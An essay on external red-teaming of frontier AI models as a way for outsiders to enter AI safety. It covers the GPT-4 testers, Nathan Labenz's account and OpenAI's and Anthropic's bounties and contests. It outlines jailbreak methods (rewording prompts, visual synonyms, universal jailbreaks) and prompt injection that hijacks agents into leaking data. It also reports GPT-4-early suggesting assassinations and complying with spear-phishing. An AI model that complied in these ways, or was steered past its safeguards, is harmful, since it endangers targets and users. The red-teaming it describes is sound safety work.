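# External red-teaming of frontier AI models as a way into AI safety for outsiders

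## What external red-teaming is, and what the testers of GPT-4 reported

Red-teaming an AI system means deliberately trying to make it behave harmfully or fail, so that its developer can find and fix the faults. The term comes from cybersecurity, where a red team plays the attacker. Testers usually attack a chatbot by writing to it. They might coax the model into explaining how to launder money, or ask it the same question about two religious groups and compare the answers. An external red teamer is a person or firm outside the developer who does this by invitation, under contract or for a prize. Companies that build frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, often bring in external red teamers before release.

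OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, has used external red-teamers since early 2022, when it asked outside experts to test its image generator DALL·E 2. Later that year it gave about fifty outsiders early access to GPT-4, the language model it released in March 2023. More than a dozen of them later described the work to a newspaper. Their accounts are a good place to start when considering whether red-teaming can help people without a position in AI safety enter the field, which tries to keep AI systems from doing serious harm.

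### How it differs from other testing

A developer's own staff also red-team its models, usually before outsiders do. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024), a white paper from the company, leaves the first choice of what to test to internal teams, who know how the company built the model and what it expects the model to do well. Internal teams can also work where trade secrets or legal constraints keep outsiders away. Outsiders bring knowledge the company lacks, such as expertise in regional politics or medicine, and have less at stake in the launch. They are only partly independent, though, because the company picks them and generally pays them.

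Some red-teaming is now automated. OpenAI's *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* (2024) explains that automated attackers produce examples in bulk but tend to repeat known tricks or invent new ones that fail. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company now trains its models against an automated red-teaming agent, GPT-Red.

External red-teaming also differs from an audit, in which an auditor measures a product against a standard set beforehand by someone other than the maker, and the product passes or fails. Red-teaming has no pass mark, so testers give the company a list of faults, and the company decides which of them count and whether to release the model anyway. Sherwood News' *The crash test dummies for new AI models*, from 2024, compares red-teaming to the crash tests that the US highway safety regulator runs on cars, though no federal law governed the AI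 equivalent. Ahmad and colleagues concede that red-teaming needs to be combined with thresholds set by outsiders and some way of holding companies to account for what testers find.

Ordinary public use also reveals faults, on a scale no test can match, but by then they harm users. For this reason, Heather Frase of Georgetown University, who tested whether GPT-4 could help criminals, wanted testing to continue after launch. "Things behave differently once they're actually in use", she told Murgia (2023) in *OpenAI’s red team*, the Financial Times article that is the main source on the GPT-4 testers. She also wanted a public ledger of incidents, like those for consumer fraud.

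### A campaign, step by step

Ahmad and colleagues call one bounded effort to test a particular model or problem a "campaign". They outline four steps: choosing the testers, choosing which version of the model to give them, providing an interface and instructions, and turning the testers' reports into evaluations. OpenAI staff wrote this two years after the GPT-4 test began, so it is best read as the company's description of how a campaign should run. The testers' own accounts are more useful for learning about retraining and retesting, which the four steps don't include.

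Choosing testers starts with threat modelling, a structured attempt to work out what could go wrong. For each area, staff ask "risks of what, to whom, posed by whom or what?" For GPT-4, they focused on the natural sciences, cybersecurity, and the possibility that the model might act autonomously or seek power. For DALL·E 3, an image generator, misleading and biased pictures mattered more. The right mix of testers can also depend on age, country, education or language. An outsider's chance of an invitation therefore depends a good deal on whether their subject is among those chosen for the next model.

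What testers can find also depends on which version of the model they get. A model without safeguards shows the most dangerous things it can do, but it is awkward to use, and faults found in it may be gone by launch. A version with safeguards lets testers look for ways around them. Only the released product has all the safeguards, including monitoring and account enforcement, and by then the public has it too. In 2022 OpenAI's testers worked with GPT-4-early, the company's name for the pre-release model before most of its safety training, and some also saw later versions.

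Red teamers often have research or business interests of their own, and early access to a model gives them a head start. Ahmad and colleagues list this as one of the risks of external red-teaming, under the label "picking early winners", but for outsiders it is also one of the better reasons to take part.

External red-teaming can be open-ended or structured. In open-ended work, the company describes the model and its known limits, then lets testers choose what to probe. In structured work, it specifies the subjects to test, the kind of attacker to imagine and the format for results. Some testers type into a chat window as a customer would. Others get an API, which lets their own programs send prompts to the model, or a rating screen that shows several answers side by side.

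*'The risk surface is massive'* (Smith, 2023) describes how one tester, Paul Röttger, worked. OpenAI approached Röttger, who had co-founded a company that detects toxic content, in the autumn of 2022. He asked GPT-4 outright for things like a terrorist group's recruitment message or advice on self-harm, and reported the cases where it complied. Ahmad and colleagues warn that thinking like an attacker and reading the model's responses can cause psychological harm, and they recommend mental health support, fair pay and informed consent for testers.

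The written record of each finding includes the prompt, the model's response, the type of harm, a severity rating and the tester's reasons for that rating. OpenAI staff then check whether an existing policy covers the case and, if so, whether the response breaks it. If no policy applies, they decide whether to write one. Röttger told Smith that testers talked most about content that is "awful but lawful", and he was uneasy that private companies draw that line with so little oversight. If testers and the company disagree about a finding, the company's view prevails.

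If the company accepts a finding, it can change the model or the safeguards around it. Testers of one DALL·E system got past its defences against sexual images by using "visual synonyms", descriptions of innocent things that look like the forbidden ones. OpenAI strengthened the defences before launch. To fix a language model, the company often trains it further, for example with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains the model towards answers that people rate highly.

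A finding can also become an automatic test for later models. For DALL·E 3, OpenAI had GPT-4 write many more prompts like the testers' and used the enlarged set to check that the system refused or reworded bad requests. GPT-4's testers noticed that it could read and write Base64, a scheme that turns data into strings of ordinary characters. OpenAI then built evaluations of whether one model could encrypt a text and another decrypt it.

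Then the tester tries again. Röttger later repeated his prompts and got refusals. A case from 2026 shows the same loop with dates and numbers. In SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), the biosecurity group records that it got access to OpenAI's model on 26 October, sent preliminary findings on 30 October, received updated versions on 6 November and delivered its final report on 13 November, four days before the public release. One of its tests asks a model to help evade the screening that DNA manufacturers apply to orders. With the separate biological filters switched off, the early version refused only 2.1% of these requests. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied a version that refused all of them. (Versions with the full production safeguards had refused throughout.)

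The last step is the system card, the report a developer publishes with a model on its tests, risks and safeguards. It may describe which versions the testers had, what they examined and a few examples that influenced decisions. GPT-4's card shows answers from GPT-4-early next to the launched model's answers to the same prompts. OpenAI also publishes the names of those who took part, which gives an outsider at least one public credit to cite.

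System cards from late 2026 focus more on institutions. Anthropic states in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 that it ran most evaluations in-house. It also states that outside evaluators tested versions with harmlessness training, without it, or both, and contributed to its launch decision. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI lists evaluations by the UK's AI Security Institute and Apollo Research, which have their own staff and methods.

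### The testers who spoke to the Financial Times

Murgia's article, published a month after GPT-4 came out, names fourteen of the testers. Three were professors: Andrew White, a chemical engineer at the University of Rochester; Maarten Sap, who studies toxic language in AI at Carnegie Mellon; and José Hernández-Orallo, an AI researcher in Valencia. Two were doctoral students, including Röttger, and one was a junior researcher. Others included Boru Gollo, a lawyer in Nairobi; a community college English teacher who was testing for learning loss; policy researchers; and Nathan Labenz, co-founder of a video-editing startup, who later wrote at length about his part. Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, is the only one listed as an AI safety specialist.

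So people got into this test without already working in the field, and some without being senior in any field. But all fourteen were affiliated with an institution or company, and most had a speciality that OpenAI could use. Geography also mattered, since the group came largely from the United States and Europe, and Gollo was the only African tester. The interviews are solid evidence of who got in, because anyone can check the testers' names and positions.

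Testers each worked between 10 and 40 hours over several months. Most of those Murgia interviewed earned about $100 an hour, which comes to $1,000 to $4,000 per person. At those hours, fifty people would have spent 500 to 2,000 hours testing GPT-4, or at most about one person's working year. The pay was too little to live on, so a tester who wanted a career in AI safety would have had to use the experience to find other work.

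Although it was small, it produced serious findings. White got GPT-4 to suggest a compound that could act as a chemical weapon. When he connected the model to scientific papers and a directory of chemical manufacturers, it also found a place to make the compound. Roya Pakzad, who runs a non-profit on technology and human rights, tested the model in English and Farsi and found that it made up more names, numbers and events in Farsi. She also found stereotypes about marginalised groups, which persisted in later versions. Gollo got prejudiced answers when he asked about particular groups.

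These three testers contributed knowledge of chemistry and of a language, and an ability to recognize prejudice, none of which requires a background in machine learning. It may have become harder for outsiders to contribute since then. Ahmad and colleagues expect that as models improve, testers will need more knowledge to judge how dangerous an answer is and more effort to produce a jailbreak, an input that gets a model to do what it was trained to refuse. SecureBio found that GPT-6.2 Astra scored about 61% on a virology test where the expert baseline was 21.6%. A biology graduate testing that model today would struggle to tell which of its answers were dangerous.

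Many of the GPT-4 testers thought OpenAI had made a rigorous assessment. Sap said the company had done "a pretty darn good job" of removing overt toxicity. He had tried hard to get the model to talk him into conversion therapy, using religious and Southern personas, and it kept pushing back. Lauren Kahn, a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, had not expected the model to give such detailed help with a cyberattack on military systems, but she and other security testers saw its answers become considerably safer over the months. But Hendrycks wanted "much more robust safety evaluations" before anyone released AI onto the internet, and OpenAI had just launched plug-ins that let ChatGPT place orders through other companies' services.

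Murgia writes that OpenAI used the testers' findings to retrain GPT-4, and this may well be right, but Kahn's and Röttger's experiences don't prove it. A tester sees only the model's answers. When a prompt works one month and fails the next, the cause could be that tester's report, somebody else's, or safety training that OpenAI would have done anyway. The company told the Financial Times that it had trained GPT-4 to refuse malicious cybersecurity requests before launch, which fits all of these explanations equally well.

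### Four testers in 2024

Sherwood News returned to the subject the following year and spoke to four people who had tested OpenAI's GPT models. Two of them were Labenz and Leonard Tang, chief executive of Haize Labs, which OpenAI paid to help red-team GPT-4o, a later model. The other two asked for anonymity because they had signed non-disclosure agreements (NDAs), which limit what a tester may tell others.

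Most of the four thought that OpenAI took safety seriously and that the process was well designed. The process was also hectic. One tester went through five or six versions of GPT-4o in three months, with a new version and specific functions to check every few weeks. Another described the OpenAI team in charge as "a bunch of very busy people trying to do infinite work". The testers still finished their tests, and OpenAI did not seem to be hurrying them. Most also said that the company listened and made changes, though they were no better able than the earlier testers to tell why a model had changed. Tang said that distrust of the leading developers' own safety claims was one reason for founding Haize Labs. He did praise Anthropic's red-teaming, but Anthropic was a customer of his firm.

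Four people is a small sample, and even the fourteen whom Murgia names leave about thirty-six of the GPT-4 testers unheard. Perhaps the others had nothing to add, or no reporter contacted them. Some may have thought the test was poor but kept quiet because of a contract or in the hope of being invited back. Two would speak to Sherwood News only anonymously, which suggests that such caution was real. This makes the generally favourable tone of the interviews harder to trust than the facts about hours, pay and professions.

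## Nathan Labenz's account of the GPT-4 red team

Nathan Labenz, one of the testers in Murgia's article, first described his part in the GPT-4 test on his podcast in March 2023, two weeks after the model's release. He left out that OpenAI had removed him from the test after he took his concerns outside the red team and to a member of the company's board. He told that part in *Did I get Sam Altman fired from OpenAI?* in November 2023, a few days after the board fired Altman, the company's chief executive. He also recorded a longer version for his podcast. The next month 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives career advice, broadcast an hour of that recording with a new interview.

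### A customer asks to join

Labenz studied chemistry at Harvard and then became an entrepreneur. His company, Waymark, makes video advertisements for small businesses. In 2022 it was paying OpenAI a couple of thousand dollars a month for access to its models and help in using them. OpenAI had few such customers then, and Waymark had a good reputation there for its feedback. In late August 2022, OpenAI emailed to invite the company to preview an unnamed model, which became GPT-4. Labenz stayed up testing it that night.

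OpenAI's own staff seemed less sure than Labenz of how capable GPT-4 was. In a customer interview, one of them asked whether the model could be useful for knowledge work, and Labenz replied that he already preferred it to going to the doctor. Steven Adler, who led the early deployment of GPT-4 at OpenAI, gave a likely reason in *OpenAI's Identity Crisis*, a 2025 episode of Labenz's podcast, The Cognitive Revolution. Staff had first used GPT-4 as a base model, which continues a text but is hard to direct, and some had wondered whether bigger models had stopped getting better.

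Confused by the interview, Labenz asked whether there was a safety review he could join, and OpenAI invited him to the red team's Slack channel. By his account, asking was enough. But OpenAI already knew him as a customer, and few outsiders could have joined this way.

Labenz says he worked on the model 80 hours a week for two months, apparently counting the first couple of weeks, when he was testing only as a customer. Eight weeks at that pace is 640 hours, far more than Murgia's testers reported, and at their usual rate he would have made $64,000. He did the work unpaid. He later heard that OpenAI paid others, but nobody there had mentioned it and he had never asked. He could work these hours without pay because he had handed the running of Waymark to a colleague a couple of months earlier, but most people trying to get into a new field couldn't do the same.

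### What he found

Labenz needed a way to tell good answers from merely plausible ones in subjects he knew little about, so he asked GPT-4 about problems he had already taken to doctors, lawyers and mechanics. In one case, a dentist had stuck a lump of material to the back of one of his teeth, and a second dentist had later ground it off. From a short description, GPT-4 suggested that the material might be a kind dentists harden with ultraviolet light, which matched what he remembered. It then recommended much the same treatment as the second dentist.

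After dozens of these tests, he concluded that GPT-4 was close to expert level on routine professional tasks but had no original insights. It could write code to order a chemical synthesis from a remotely operated laboratory, but it couldn't discover a new cancer drug. (He has since moved on from that view: the subtitle of a conference talk that Labenz gave in 2025, *Superintelligence Scouting Report*, begins with "Eureka Moments".)

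Labenz's old appointments were a small sample, and OpenAI had told testers not to run benchmarks, the fixed sets of questions researchers use to compare models. He instead typed in individual benchmark questions by hand, which he admits skirted the rule. At least twice during those two months, researchers published papers reporting that language models could not do a particular task, and he found that GPT-4 could.

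The model also did whatever he asked. OpenAI didn't tell testers how it had trained GPT-4-early, but Labenz inferred that the company had used "purely helpful" RLHF. Nothing in that training marked any request as bad, so the model learned to satisfy all of them. When he played a radical who wanted to slow down AI, it eventually recommended assassinating leading people in the field, and gave names and a reason for each. The GPT-4-early answers that OpenAI published show the same general pattern.

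Late in the project, testers got a "safety" version, which OpenAI told them to expect would refuse requests in every prohibited category. The model refused when Labenz asked bluntly how to kill as many people as possible, but it answered when he simply reworded the question or tried other easy variations. When he reported this, staff asked whether he was using the right version and said they couldn't reproduce the problem. Adler's recollection supports Labenz's account. He told Labenz in 2025 that the early refusals were "very brittle".

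Labenz did not think GPT-4 was capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and he told OpenAI that he supported its release. But he warned that without progress on safety, a successor might be too dangerous to release, because capabilities seemed to be growing much faster than OpenAI's ability to control them. He had weaker evidence for this difference in pace. Two months with one model can show that its safeguards fail, but a tester who sees only a few versions, chosen by the company, can't tell how quickly the company's safety work is advancing.

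### A red team short of guidance

In his essay, Labenz also complains about the red team itself. He counted about 30 participants. Half were engaged, and most had little skill in writing prompts. That skill mattered more in 2022 than it does now, because a clumsy prompt could hide what a model could do. One tester reported no improvement over GPT-3, OpenAI's model from 2020. Labenz was sure the prompt was at fault, and he would answer such reports with a prompt that worked better. For a while he was writing about half the posts in the channel.

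OpenAI's staff offered little direction or feedback, so anyone who joined to learn how to red-team would have had to learn it mostly alone. Labenz learned this way, and by the end he knew a great deal about benchmarks, a subject he had known little about when he started.

OpenAI staff told Labenz just as little about the launch. He asked when it would be and whether OpenAI had set any conditions for it. They told him that the model he was testing was not the final version and that release was some way off. They said they also had a plan for controlling more powerful models but could not tell him anything about it. He was asking only for some reason to believe that the safeguards would keep up, not for training methods or the size of the model.

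### From the red team to the board

Around October 2022 Labenz told the staff in charge that they were putting him in "an uncomfortable position". He felt that if they could tell him nothing more, he had to tell someone else. They were friendly and neither encouraged nor forbade him. He also sent written reports to some of OpenAI's wider leadership.

He then consulted a few friends and contacts in AI safety. They had heard rumours about GPT-4 but no credible summary of what it could do, so he gave them one. They agreed that the gap he described was worrying. They advised him to keep the matter out of public view and go to the board of the non-profit that governed OpenAI, some of whose members were there because they cared about AI safety. They put him in touch with a board member.

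This director had seen a demonstration of GPT-4 and heard that it was good, but had never used it. Labenz recalls the director saying, "I'm confident I could get access to it if I wanted to." Labenz, who had been using the model for two months as a customer of the company, was astonished. He urged the director to try it and to find out whether control was keeping pace with capability. The director thanked him and promised to look into it.

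Soon afterwards, the staff running the red team asked Labenz to join a video call. They said they had heard he was talking to people outside OpenAI, and told him his part in the project was over. Another tester he had consulted had reported him. Labenz thinks this person feared that news of such a powerful model would speed up the race to build more. The director then sent him a note saying that the team had said he was guilty of "indiscretions", so the director would handle the matter internally from then on. Labenz considered going to a newspaper or a member of Congress, but decided to wait.

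OpenAI had a fair complaint. A company that shares an unreleased model relies on its testers to keep quiet, and Labenz described GPT-4 to several people whom he trusted but OpenAI had not chosen. If every tester did that, the model would not stay secret for long. His defence is that he spoke to only a few people, published nothing, warned the team beforehand and stayed within the chain of command by going to the board.

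That is a good answer for talking to the director, whose job was to oversee the company. It doesn't justify talking to his friends, who were outside any chain of command. But he reached the director through them, and he mentions no official route past the team running the test. An outsider without friends like his would probably have got no further than that team. By his account, the staff objected to his talking to outsiders, so the episode doesn't prove that OpenAI punished him for going to the board.

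He later wrote to the team that telling testers so little was risky, because some might become radicalised. OpenAI replied that it had learned from the first round and would do some things differently. He still held this view in 2025, when he told a former OpenAI director, in The Cognitive Revolution's *Helen Toner*, that the secrecy asked of him was "too much".

### His change of mind, and how it has held up

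A few weeks after removing Labenz, OpenAI launched ChatGPT, using GPT-3.5 instead of the stronger GPT-4. He tried all his red-team prompts on it the first day. People found jailbreaks within hours, but the safeguards were far better than anything he had seen in the test. He concluded that OpenAI was trying out its safety methods on a weaker model first, and he emailed the team to say how glad he was.

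More reassurance came in 2023, when Altman spoke publicly about the chance that AI could mean "lights out for all of us". In July OpenAI announced its Superalignment team, which was to use a fifth of the computing power the company had secured to work out, within four years, how to control AI systems much smarter than people. OpenAI and other developers also signed voluntary commitments at the White House that included outside testing of new models. Labenz had asked for independent audits in his red-team report. By the time of his interview with 80,000 Hours, he thought that OpenAI's approach, which had looked possibly negligent from inside the test, was "certainly not negligent", though it might still prove inadequate. He also gave Altman credit for not using competition with China as an excuse to move fast.

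Several of these reasons have since weakened. OpenAI dissolved the Superalignment team in May 2024, less than a year after announcing it and after both its leaders had left. One of them, Jan Leike, wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Ropek (2026), in *OpenAI disbands mission alignment team*, reported that another group with a safety brief had been disbanded and its members moved to other roles. Labenz himself noticed the change on China. In the 2025 interview on The Cognitive Revolution, he called OpenAI's advice to the White House escalatory and quoted Altman as saying that the choice was "our values or their values", with no third way.

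Outside testing has lasted better. SecureBio and the UK's AI Security Institute, for example, tested OpenAI's 2026 models. Adler partly confirmed Labenz's reading of the ChatGPT launch. He said that OpenAI held GPT-4 back because its safeguards weren't ready, but he did not describe ChatGPT as a planned trial run, which Labenz had admitted in 2023 was his own inference. By 2025 Labenz described his view of OpenAI as a roller coaster, with perhaps ten turning points, split about evenly between good and bad.

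Labenz kept one complaint even when he trusted OpenAI most. During the test, he had told the model to carry out spear-phishing, a scam aimed at a particular person, and to get the target's mother's maiden name, stating explicitly in the prompt that this was a crime. Every version of GPT-4 complied until November 2023, when GPT-4 Turbo refused that wording but still complied if he asked less blatantly. He reran the prompt after each update and reported the result, and OpenAI thanked him each time. Labenz saw no sign that OpenAI had turned his finding into an automatic test, and the company may have judged the problem not worth fixing.

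### The board crisis of November 2023

On 17 November 2023 the board fired Altman, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Most of the staff threatened to leave, and within days he was back. Labenz doubted that his warning had much to do with the firing, and thought that at most it had planted a seed. But he offered his conversation with the director as an example of what the board might have meant. He argued that the director would have tried GPT-4 if Altman had made clear how important it was.

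Labenz didn't know what Altman had told the board, and the director could have asked for access at any time. Labenz says he blames everyone involved.

Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Labenz for 80,000 Hours, warned listeners that nearly everyone involved in the dispute denied that it was about any specific disagreement over safety. He thought this was in some tension with Labenz's explanation, but still found it plausible that the board doubted whether OpenAI's leaders were taking their work seriously enough.

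Helen Toner, one of the directors who voted to fire Altman, gave her reasons in a May 2024 podcast interview, which Fortune covered in *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was...* (2024). She said Altman had several times given the board inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety processes, so the directors could not tell how well those processes worked. She also said they had learned about ChatGPT from Twitter. OpenAI did not respond to Fortune. Her complaint makes Labenz's picture of a poorly informed board more believable, although it doesn't confirm his account of his own meeting. It also complicates his change of mind because, according to Toner, OpenAI had not told its board about the launch that first restored his trust in the company.

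Labenz was less reliable on why the board acted when it did. In the interview with Wiblin, he said a research breakthrough had probably helped prompt the decision, though he stressed that he was speculating. Toner told him in 2025 that reports that a breakthrough known as Q* had influenced the decision were "totally false".

The board now seems to take a closer interest in releases. Zico Kolter, who chairs its safety committee, testified in court that the committee has delayed model releases, according to Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign that has pressed for non-profit control of OpenAI. The OpenAI Foundation has also announced that Paul Christiano is joining the board and that committee. Christiano founded the Alignment Research Center, which tested GPT-4 in 2022. Labenz thinks the center did better work on the model than he did.

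### How far to trust the account

Labenz is the only source for the story of the escalation, which he told a year later without naming anyone. He says the director's remark about getting access feels "tattooed on my brain", but he has recalled it so often that he thinks the memory may be a little corrupted. He is also the only source for OpenAI's reasons for removing him. Adler confirmed details of the model and its safeguards but did not discuss the removal. Toner says she is still bound by confidentiality about the board's conversations. In 2025 Labenz mentioned to her that they had last spoken while he was on the red team and she was on the board, but neither said that conversation was the meeting in his story.

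Labenz also counted fewer testers than the Financial Times did, and he judges the programme more harshly than many of the testers the newspaper interviewed. Both accounts could be right, since he may have counted the people he could see in one Slack channel, and the test went on for months after he left. He has since accepted that he saw only "a slice in time".

His omissions in March 2023 are a bigger problem. In The Cognitive Revolution episode *OpenAI's GPT-4 Discussion with Red Teamer Nathan Labenz and Erik Torenberg*, he said that "eventually the program wound down" and did not mention the director or his own removal. He later said he had kept quiet because he thought the story would come across as an attack on OpenAI and he didn't want to advertise the spear-phishing weakness to criminals. He was also worried about Waymark, which OpenAI featured on its website, and after "a little bit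 of tit for tat" from OpenAI he didn't want more.

These reasons are believable, and he is unlikely to have invented the story, since eventually telling it did him no obvious good with OpenAI. But for eight months, anyone who relied on his public account of the red team would have thought it ended normally.

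## Networks, bounties and contests open to outsiders

Labenz joined the GPT-4 test because he was already an OpenAI customer. An outsider without that connection can try a tester network, a bug bounty or a contest. The organisers' published terms cover who may apply, what they may test and what they could earn, but rarely how many people apply or get in.

### The OpenAI Red Teaming Network

In September 2023, six months after releasing GPT-4, OpenAI invited applications to a standing network of outside experts. It wanted people to call on at any stage of a model's development, instead of choosing a new group before each launch. Alignment, the study of how to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, was only one of the 26 fields of interest OpenAI listed, which also included chemistry, child safety, law, anthropology and linguistics.

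Applicants needed expertise or experience in a relevant field and could not have conflicts of interest. They did not need AI experience or technical ability, but speaking more than one language helped. By these criteria, the network suited a nurse or lawyer curious about AI safety better than a student who had not yet specialised.

Members might work as little as 5 to 10 hours a year, which is very little time to learn a new trade. OpenAI chose people for each project and planned to favour new perspectives in later ones, so one invitation didn't make the next more likely. It paid members for project work but published no rate.

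Members worked under an NDA, and OpenAI warned that projects might stay confidential indefinitely, so a member who found something impressive might never be able to show it to an employer. Members could still publish their own research and take other work.

OpenAI closed applications on 1 December 2023 and said it might reopen them "in the near future". It later removed that line, and its page still listed applications as closed in November 2026. Unless OpenAI is recruiting privately, newcomers can't get in this way.

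When OpenAI launched the network, it also encouraged people to write automatic tests for its public collection. One of OpenAI's own examples measures how well one AI system can trick another into saying a secret word. Writing a test like that is less glamorous than getting early access to a model, but anyone can read the test, including an employer.

### Bounties for jailbreaks

A bug bounty is a standing offer to pay outsiders for fault reports that meet published rules. Software companies have long used them, but AI developers were slow to pay for faults in what their models write. OpenAI left model safety problems out of its first bounty in 2023, arguing that they "are not individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed", according to TechRadar's *OpenAI will give researchers up to 20k for finding security flaws*. Axios' *Anthropic wants to pay hackers to find model flaws* (2024)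 reported that no technology company yet had a formal way to pay independent researchers for finding safety flaws in a chatbot's answers.

That August, Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, one that works across many questions, against safeguards it had not yet released. This partly answers OpenAI's objection. Anthropic sets a fixed list of forbidden questions, and a tester succeeds by getting the model to answer all of them, which is much easier to judge than whether a model is "safe".

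Anthropic's bounty for a universal jailbreak was very hard to win. *Constitutional Classifiers* describes how participants tried to get past filters that block dangerous requests and answers, using ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The 183 active participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more, about 16 hours each, and none found a universal jailbreak.

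Anthropic then put a demonstration version online for an open challenge from 3 to 10 February 2025, and this time participants broke it. HackerOne, which ran the bounty with Anthropic, reports 339 researchers and more than 300,000 chat interactions in *How Anthropic's Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test*. Four teams shared $55,000, an average of about $160 per participant, though nearly all participants received nothing.

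Later bounties have paid more and been harder to enter. In Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* (2025), the maximum reward rose to $25,000, and the company asked for experienced red teamers or people who had shown they could find jailbreaks. It started with testers from the previous year's programme. When the bounty ended in May 2025, Anthropic moved its testers to a new one for Claude Opus 4, which was still taking applications. For someone who gets in, being moved to the next programme may be worth more than the small chance of a prize. Anthropic's *Voluntary Commitments* still mentioned a bounty for its classifiers in June 2026, but gave no reward or closing date.

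OpenAI began a similar series in July 2025. *Agent bio bug bounty* (2025) offered $25,000 to the first tester to find one prompt that would get ChatGPT agent to answer ten biological and chemical safety questions, starting from a new conversation. The first team to get all ten answers with several prompts would get $10,000. Applicants gave their affiliation, a short summary of their track record and a 150-word plan, and OpenAI wanted experience in red-teaming, security, or chemical and biological risk. It also invited people from its list of trusted testers.

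OpenAI's *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025) kept the same rewards but also required that the winning prompt not set off the company's moderation. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026), which took applications from April to June, had five questions and let testers use the model only in Codex Desktop, an OpenAI coding application. The NDA covered every prompt, answer, finding and message.

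In July 2026 OpenAI (2026) turned this into a permanent private programme and doubled the main reward to $50,000. It named GPT-5.6 as the model to test after 27 July and said it would tell participants about later changes. It now accepts applications all year, and applicants give their name, affiliation and experience on the form.

The rules of the earlier rounds were harsh on anyone who came second. OpenAI reserved the $25,000 for the first universal jailbreak, and it could make smaller awards for partial success but didn't promise any. A tester could work for weeks, miss the prize by a day, and be barred by the NDA from showing anyone the result.

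Anthropic's newest programme, on HackerOne, takes reports of cybersecurity jailbreaks. It followed a jailbreak by Amazon researchers, who got Claude Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, provide code to exploit one. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*, reported that this led the US government to put export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and that Anthropic suspended both models worldwide. The government lifted the controls after 19 days. Anthropic brought Fable 5 back on 1 July 2026 with a stronger classifier and the HackerOne programme.

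Anthropic announced no reward for these reports, but it published a draft scale for rating them from 0 to 4. The rating depends on how much a jailbreak lets attackers do beyond what their existing tools allow, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work and skill it takes to use, and how easily attackers could discover it. A jailbreak that adds nothing to existing tools scores 0, however clever it is.

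Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. If a jailbreak had got a model to find Log4Shell before anyone else could, it would have rated as severe, but the same jailbreak would score 0 today because every scanner detects the flaw. So a tester now has to know what attackers can already do, as well as how to get round a model's refusals. Fable 5 won't be much help to testers who want to practise, because its classifiers also aim to block hands-on hacking and bug-bounty work until Anthropic has better ways to tell who is asking.

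### Bounties for hijacked agents

The bounties that anyone can enter mostly cover a different kind of fault. In March 2026 OpenAI launched a public Safety Bug Bounty (OpenAI, 2026) aimed largely at AI agents, which are systems that browse the web, run code or otherwise act for a user. It pays for reports of prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the agent reads. For example, a tester might plant text on a web page that makes a stranger's agent send out private data. To qualify, the attack has to work at least half the time.

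The programme also covers leaks of OpenAI's confidential information and ways to evade account bans. It excludes ordinary jailbreaks, such as getting a model to be rude or to repeat facts easily found with a search engine. Much of what the GPT-4 testers did in a chat window would not qualify for a bounty.

News reports give very different figures for the maximum reward because OpenAI runs two bounties. According to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks*, the safety bounty pays up to $7,500, and only for a severe, consistently reproducible problem with clear recommendations for fixing it. The $100,000 maximum is for the older security bounty, according to DIGIT.

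OpenAI raised its bounty rewards in November 2026. *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes the increases as applying to security vulnerabilities and doesn't mention the safety bounty. OpenAI also mentioned the increases in a post about defending its own systems. The maximum safety reward therefore still appears to be $7,500. OpenAI now pays up to 23 times as much for a security flaw, so conventional hacking is probably the better skill to learn for someone who mainly wants to earn money from bounties.

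Anthropic makes a similar distinction. Under rules from May 2026, its public bounty covers its infrastructure and code, and it asks people to email jailbreaks and other model problems separately. Testers must supply a working demonstration, and Anthropic may reject AI-written reports that nobody has checked. Its publication terms are more generous than OpenAI's NDAs, since it supports testers' right to publish what they find, provided they wait for its written confirmation.

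Google, the parent of Google DeepMind, launched a bounty for its AI products in October 2025. The main rewards are up to $20,000 for making a flagship product take harmful actions, or $30,000 with bonuses, and $15,000 for extracting sensitive data, according to Expert Insights' *Google Launches AI Vulnerability Reward Program With Payouts Up To $30,000*. Problems with the content of a model's answers don't qualify. TechRadar's *Google launches AI bug bounties* reports that Google had already paid more than $430,000 for faults in AI products over about two years, a substantial sum but not enough for many people to live on.

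### Gray Swan's Arena

Gray Swan, a security company in Pittsburgh, tests models for Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind before release. It also runs the Arena, a public website where people compete for prizes by getting AI models to break their rules. The Arena is the easiest current route for a beginner to enter.

Kahn (2026), in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*, reports that the first Arena, in September 2024, was mostly about chatbots. Contestants broke every developer's models. Some Chinese open-source models broke within minutes, while those from OpenAI and Anthropic took many hours but usually broke within about a day. The top performer was a lawyer from Melbourne. The community's Discord chat server grew to about 15,000 members, not all of whom were necessarily active testers.

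Gray Swan relaunched the Arena in October 2026 with a prompt-injection contest that ran until 2 November. Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI sponsored $300,000 in prizes. A person had to supervise each agent being tested, and Gray Swan would ban anyone who ignored a misbehaving agent. The new site also offers training certificates, as well as beginner challenges between contests. Gray Swan may invite the best performers to work on tests for its clients. In its private arenas, vetted testers sign NDAs and sometimes get models without safeguards.

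Matt Fredrikson, Gray Swan's chief executive, told Kahn that the work now takes much more technical skill. Testers once only had to out-argue a chatbot, but now they have to set up an environment for an agent and place the attack somewhere the agent will look. He said that fewer people are both able and willing to do this, and that the community would be shrinking if the company hadn't worked to retain its members. But he thinks an undergraduate without a technical background could become "pretty competent" without years of experience.

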